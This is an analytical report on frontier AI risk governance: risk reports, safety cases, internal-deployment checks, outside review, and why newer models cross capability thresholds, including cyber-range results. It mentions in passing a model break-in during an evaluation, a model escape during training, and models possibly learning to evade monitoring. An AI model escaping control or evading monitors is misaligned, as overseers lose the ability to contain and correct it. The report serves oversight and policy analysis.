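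Anthropic's risk reports assess the risk that remains for each threat model once safeguards are in place. The policy specifies absolute risk, which matters because a dangerous model can seem safe when compared with an equally dangerous competitor.

Such an assessment is wrong if the company believes a safeguard is running when it isn't. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters for dangerous biology were off for all traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models without these filters. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing alerted the company.

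Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no worrying misuse in them, which is fairly reassuring about the outcome. But the gap began in the month Anthropic activated its stricter protections and was still open when it published its February risk report, so the company rated the danger from known weapons without knowing that part of its defence was missing. Companies should test filters after release as well as before, regularly sending harmless test messages through every route into a model to check that the filters respond.

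### The documents and the people who decide

Companies set out their reasoning in three kinds of document.

| Document | What it covers | When the company writes it | What it should establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model | Usually for the model's release | What the model can do, how it behaves and which safeguards it has |
| Anthropic's risk report | All its public models and the riskiest internal ones | Every three to six months | How much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it |
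| Safety case, as OpenAI proposes it | A frontier training run | Before the run continues | That the evidence supports continuing |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) breaks its argument about sabotage into numbered claims. One is about what people would expect from experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and another is about the results of alignment tests. This structure lets a critic challenge one claim and see what else depends on it. The drawback of a risk report is that it can come late. It describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and by then the company may have been using them for months.

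A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Because the argument comes before the decision, a weak one can stop the work. However, OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal and doubts they can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Another weakness is that the people who write a safety case usually want the project to continue.

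At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who run the business make the final decision. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide, and they send the decision and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that oversees the policy with the board. Neither body has to approve the report unless the decision relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

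Written disagreement makes bad news harder to ignore. Anthropic (2025) published its pilot sabotage report together with reviews from METR and from an internal team whose job is to find weaknesses in its safety arguments. Its current policy doesn't require it to publish internal criticism, and some internal checks have weakened. In February the policy called for separate internal reviewers and guaranteed the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. The July version commits Anthropic only to seeking internal feedback and giving the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Staff can still report breaches of the policy anonymously. A company could also publish how many of its experts disagreed with a ruling and why, which would reveal little about how it trains its models.

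### Checks before internal use

Early policies focused on release, but much of the danger now comes before it, because staff may give a new model access to source code and company servers weeks before customers can use it. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review and six weeks before the model's system card came out.

Anthropic's policy does not require such a review. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next risk report must then cover how the company decided to start using the model. Outsiders can therefore see the decision only after the model is in use.

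OpenAI's rules now place more checks before internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage:

- During research, the model stays in an isolated environment, and OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring.
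- Before staff can use the model outside that environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. It also replays past coding work and installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version would have.
- Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and reviews the alerts that the model set off during internal use. Outside groups also test the most capable models.

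If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the model. The published rules don't make clear how much evidence is enough, so outsiders can't yet judge how strict the reviews are.

Tests before internal use will still miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways when a limited group of staff used it. Existing tests had not caught these problems. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to write new tests. This is a good argument for starting internal use with a few people and limited permissions.

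The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation and September's escape happened during training, so even a check before internal use would have come too late for either. For such models, the useful decision is whether to continue training or testing at all. Yet only eight of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 had conditions for halting development, and nine had conditions for halting deployment.

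### What outside reviewers can see and publish

The quality of an outside review depends on the reviewer's access, time and freedom to publish. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning, instructions for OpenAI's harness and written answers about the company's safety practices. This is good access for testing a model's abilities, but METR noted that it could not have checked whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring without much deeper access to the company's systems.

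METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Informally, both sides understood that the staff would only check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR thinks it reasonable for companies to protect their trade secrets, and few would share them without that protection. A better contract would let the company remove specific technical facts but not block conclusions.

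Anthropic's policy comes closer to this for full reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers receive the report except for anything the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may not disclose confidential details such as a model's size, but they may criticise the report, the redactions and the company's conduct. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

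However, the policy rarely requires such a review. It requires one when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the research-automation threshold, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. thezvi notes that the trust did not ask for a review of the August report and thinks it should next time.

Anthropic ruled in November that it had met the research-automation threshold, so a full review may now be compulsory. But the policy refers to a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its ruling on models it expects to build. The company could argue that no model in its next report qualifies. It could settle the question by committing to the review now.

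Timing limits what a review can change. Under the policy, reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, after the chief executive and the scaling officer have approved it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the February report's reasoning. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response and published an updated review in May that anticipated the changes (METR, 2026). The criticism improved the public record, but by then Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than the report covered, for over two months. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust see a report. Finishing them before the executives decide would be better still.

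### Law and promise

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess capability thresholds. The law lets each developer choose its own thresholds but requires it to follow its framework. This turns some promises into legal duties, though a developer may be able to rewrite a promise it finds inconvenient. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy four times between February and July 2026.

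The European Union's AI Act is also law, but companies choose whether to sign the code of practice that helps them comply with it. For each serious risk they identify, signatories agree to define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories therefore always have a next tier defined, but they may no longer have tests that can show when a model reaches it.

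In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how the company meets Californian and European requirements. The document covers weapons, cyber attack and loss of control, and describes OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation as still at an early stage. The Preparedness Framework, which remains in use, includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its scaling policy. Anyone who wants to know whether a company must keep a promise should therefore check which document contains it.

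Laws that rely on company frameworks can only be as strict as those frameworks. Legislators were increasingly treating the frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable, so Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they will have to choose their auditors before they know what standards the audits should apply.

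## Why a new model crosses a threshold that its predecessor did not

When a company judges two successive models differently, the newer one is often more capable. But the testers may also have given the newer model a better harness or a different test, and the company may have rewritten its threshold or added safeguards in between.

### Four possible causes

| What changed | Comparison that isolates it | Sign that this is the cause |
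|---|---|---|
| The model | Run both models on the same test with the same harness and budget | The new model still scores higher |
| The set-up | Run the old model with the new harness, tools and budget | The old model's score rises |
| The test or scoring | Run the old model on the new test, or rescore its old runs under the new rules | The old model's score changes |
| The policy or safeguards | Apply the old and new rules to the same evidence, then compare the safeguards | The decision changes but the scores do not |

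Changing the model and the harness together can raise a score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an old model passes 20% of tasks in an old harness and 35% in a new one, while a new model passes 50% in the old harness and 80% in the new one. A company that tested each model only in the harness used at the time would report a rise from 20% to 80%. Changing only the model adds 30 points, and changing only the harness adds 15. The other 15 appear only when both change, perhaps because the new model makes good use of a memory tool that the old one rarely used. Testers need to run both models in both harnesses to separate these effects.

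GPT-5.6 Sol's results show why the old model should be rerun on the new test. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 10%. When Irregular later compared it with GPT-6 Astra on a 226-challenge version, Sol solved 15% and Astra 38%. Comparing Astra's 38% with Sol's earlier 10% would suggest that Astra did about four times as well, but on the same version it did about two and a half times as well. Sol was the same model both times, so its higher second score must have come from something else, such as new challenges, a changed harness or luck.

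Between the same two reports, Sol's average scores on Irregular's single-skill tasks fell by four to six points in all three categories, so a gap of that size between two models may mean very little.

Testers can't always rerun an old model. When METR (2026) revised its time-horizon tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed a substantially different harness, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Developers could help by keeping each model available to evaluators until they have run the same tests on its successor.

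### How steady improvement produces a sudden crossing

The earlier calculation for a 32-step attack applies to any task in which a single error ruins the result. If a task has 100 steps and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right with probability p succeeds with probability p^100. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 90% of the time. A test of single steps would show a difference of only 0.9 percentage points between them.

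Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate the number of steps, H, that an agent can complete with success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, that rises to about 693 steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a similar idea to tasks measured by how long they take a human. If agents fail at a constant rate per minute of that time, halving the rate doubles the length of task they can complete with either a 50% or an 80% success rate.

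A trigger score can make steady progress look abrupt. If four successive releases have error rates per step of 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%, their success rates on the 100-step task are 13%, 37%, 61% and 78%. With a trigger of 50%, the third release is the first to reach it, although it halved the error rate just as the second did.

A jump from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding is harder to explain by compounding. To go from 5% to 90%, an agent would have to cut its per-step error rate about 28-fold, whether the task had 100 steps or 1,000. The jump is easier to explain if the old model could not do one essential step. An agent that handles 99 steps perfectly but can never find the flaw it needs for the last one scores zero. A successor that can find that flaw may score nearly 100%.

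### When agents repair their errors

Real agents can notice some of their mistakes and fix them. If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors, its chance of completing n steps is:

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

The table gives the result for 100 steps.

| Error rate per step | Repairs none | Repairs half | Repairs 90% | Repairs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 37% | 82% | 98% |
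| 1% | 37% | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

In this formula, repairing 90% of errors helps as much as making 90% fewer. In practice, repairs use time and tokens, and some errors are permanent. An intruder who sets off an alarm can't undo it, so avoiding errors matters more when defenders are watching.

Studies of failed runs suggest that poor recovery held many earlier agents back. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failures. In 72% of them, the agents' records contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fixed it.

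Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to get information from a coworker named Alex Turner. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply.

A sample of failed runs leaves out those in which the agent fixed its errors and succeeded, so it can't show how often agents recover. But even failed runs contain errors that were not decisive. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs, and only one error in each run was critical.

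Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total, then planted wrong answers in their earlier turns. Models, including larger ones, made more mistakes later when more of those answers were wrong. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model passed 76% of short tasks but 22% of tasks about four times as long, below the 33% that independent errors would predict. But the average across the study's ten models fell from 76% to 51%, a smaller drop than independent errors would predict.

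*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares prevention and repair more directly, using agents trained on examples of different lengths and sorting their successes on 36 tasks by hand. Agents trained on the longest examples anticipated the problem in 54 successes, compared with 42 for those trained on the shortest. They made an error and repaired it in 42 successes, compared with 27. Prevention remained more common, and the difference between gains of 12 and 15 is too small to show that either matters more. Together, the studies suggest that recovery was the bigger weakness of earlier agents, but they do not show that better recovery explains most of the recent progress.

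### What changed in the models

Reinforcement learning on long tasks can improve both prevention and repair. A model trained only to continue text tends to repeat the kinds of mistakes already in it, but one rewarded for finishing a task benefits from correcting them. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is one reason the reasoning models were unaffected by earlier errors. Another possible reason is that these models worked out each turn afresh. The length of the training examples also seems to matter. In the study that compared prevention and repair, the pass rate on five tasks was 50% with the shortest examples and 80% with the longest, though it dipped at intermediate lengths.

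Longer reasoning lets a model work through more steps before it answers. On the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one answer without reasoning. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. The effect of reasoning was large, but these are 2025 models on a very simple task, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents.

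Better use of tools leaves the model with fewer steps to get right. If an agent writes a program that correctly does 90 steps of a 100-step task, only ten remain, and 99% reliability on each of those gives about a 90% chance of success. Writing the program is a step that can go wrong, but the agent can test the program before relying on it.

Memory has changed too. According to OpenAI, an agent that repeatedly summarises a long session can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier context. The change is partly in the harness, which has to store the notes, and partly in the model, which has to write useful ones. Testers should give the old model the same feature before crediting the new one with a better memory.

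Only OpenAI could measure how much each change in training contributed to Astra's skills, because that would require training versions of the model without that change.

### Cheaper attempts

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a budget that buys 10 attempts at an attack this year buys 130 next year. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10% to 73%, even if the models are no better at it.

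The rate varies greatly between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Evaluators should therefore measure the price of the particular attack they are worried about rather than apply the average.

A new frontier model may also cost more than its predecessor. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. On a general index, Astra used fewer tokens than Sol for similar performance but still cost more overall. Irregular found that Astra's successful hacking runs were substantially cheaper than Sol's, but that result assumes both models cost the same per token. Testers should compare models at equal token budgets to assess ability, and at equal cost to assess what an attacker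 could afford.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy

On AISI's hardest cyber range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Both models faced the same range, so a new test does not explain the difference. Refusals are also unlikely to explain it, because AISI had disabled both models' cyber safeguards.

A new policy does not explain OpenAI's ratings either. OpenAI had rated Sol High, and it rated Astra Critical under the existing definition.

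The remaining explanations are the model and the set-up. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's warning that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Time limits can change such a result. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took about 43 hours or more, so at least half would have failed under a 24-hour limit. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median was about 15 hours, would then have looked like the model that made the breakthrough.

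Other tests suggest that most of the difference came from the model. On Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. An earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested models on a 32-step network attack. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%. A larger budget might have helped Sol, but it would have had to help Sol far more than it helped those older models to explain the difference from Astra.

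The size of the jump also suggests that Astra had gained a skill that Sol lacked. If errors compound as in the formula above, raising Irregular's average from 27% to 59% requires cutting unrepaired errors by a factor of about 2.5. The same improvement would raise a 5% chance of solving Zero Energy to only about 30%, which would make eleven successes in a row extremely unlikely. This calculation is rough because Irregular's averages combine scenarios of different difficulty. Zero Energy had no planted way in, so the missing skill may be the original security research that AISI saw from both Astra models.

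AISI could check by giving Sol the flaws and tools that Astra found or built. If Sol then finished the attack, its weakness was in finding or building them. If it still failed, the weakness was probably in carrying out a long plan. AISI should also rerun Sol with a much larger budget. Until someone runs these tests, the evidence favours a better model as the main cause but can't show how much of the gap a better set-up would close.

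General benchmarks would not have predicted such a large difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 90 Elo points above Sol on long office tasks. By the usual Elo formula, judges would therefore prefer Astra's work about 63% of the time.

### When a company approves a more capable model

A company can approve a model it considers more dangerous than the last one. OpenAI rated Astra Critical but released it because it judged that new safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. It also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. According to Thesis9, OpenAI tightened the safeguards again for GPT-6.2 Astra and added extra vetting for people who wanted broader access.

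An approval like this is justified only if the safeguards work. Refusals fail 8.5% of the time and attackers can keep trying, so OpenAI depends heavily on its other layers of protection. It is therefore important to test all the layers together.

A rewritten threshold, such as the novel-weapons threshold that Anthropic revised in May, can also change a verdict without making anyone safer.

The company's ruling is the best place to find out why two models were classified differently. If the company rules that a model has crossed a threshold but is safe to release, the approval depends on safeguards, and the system card should report how well they worked on that model. If the company rules that a model has not crossed the threshold, although an earlier model with lower scores had, the test or the threshold has probably changed. The reader can then find the policy version in force for each ruling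 and apply the older wording to the newer model's results.

Companies could make it much easier to tell why a new model crossed a threshold that its predecessor did not. Whenever a company rewrites a threshold, it could judge its next model under both the old and the new wording and publish both results. It could also say whether it would have approved the new model with its predecessor's safeguards.
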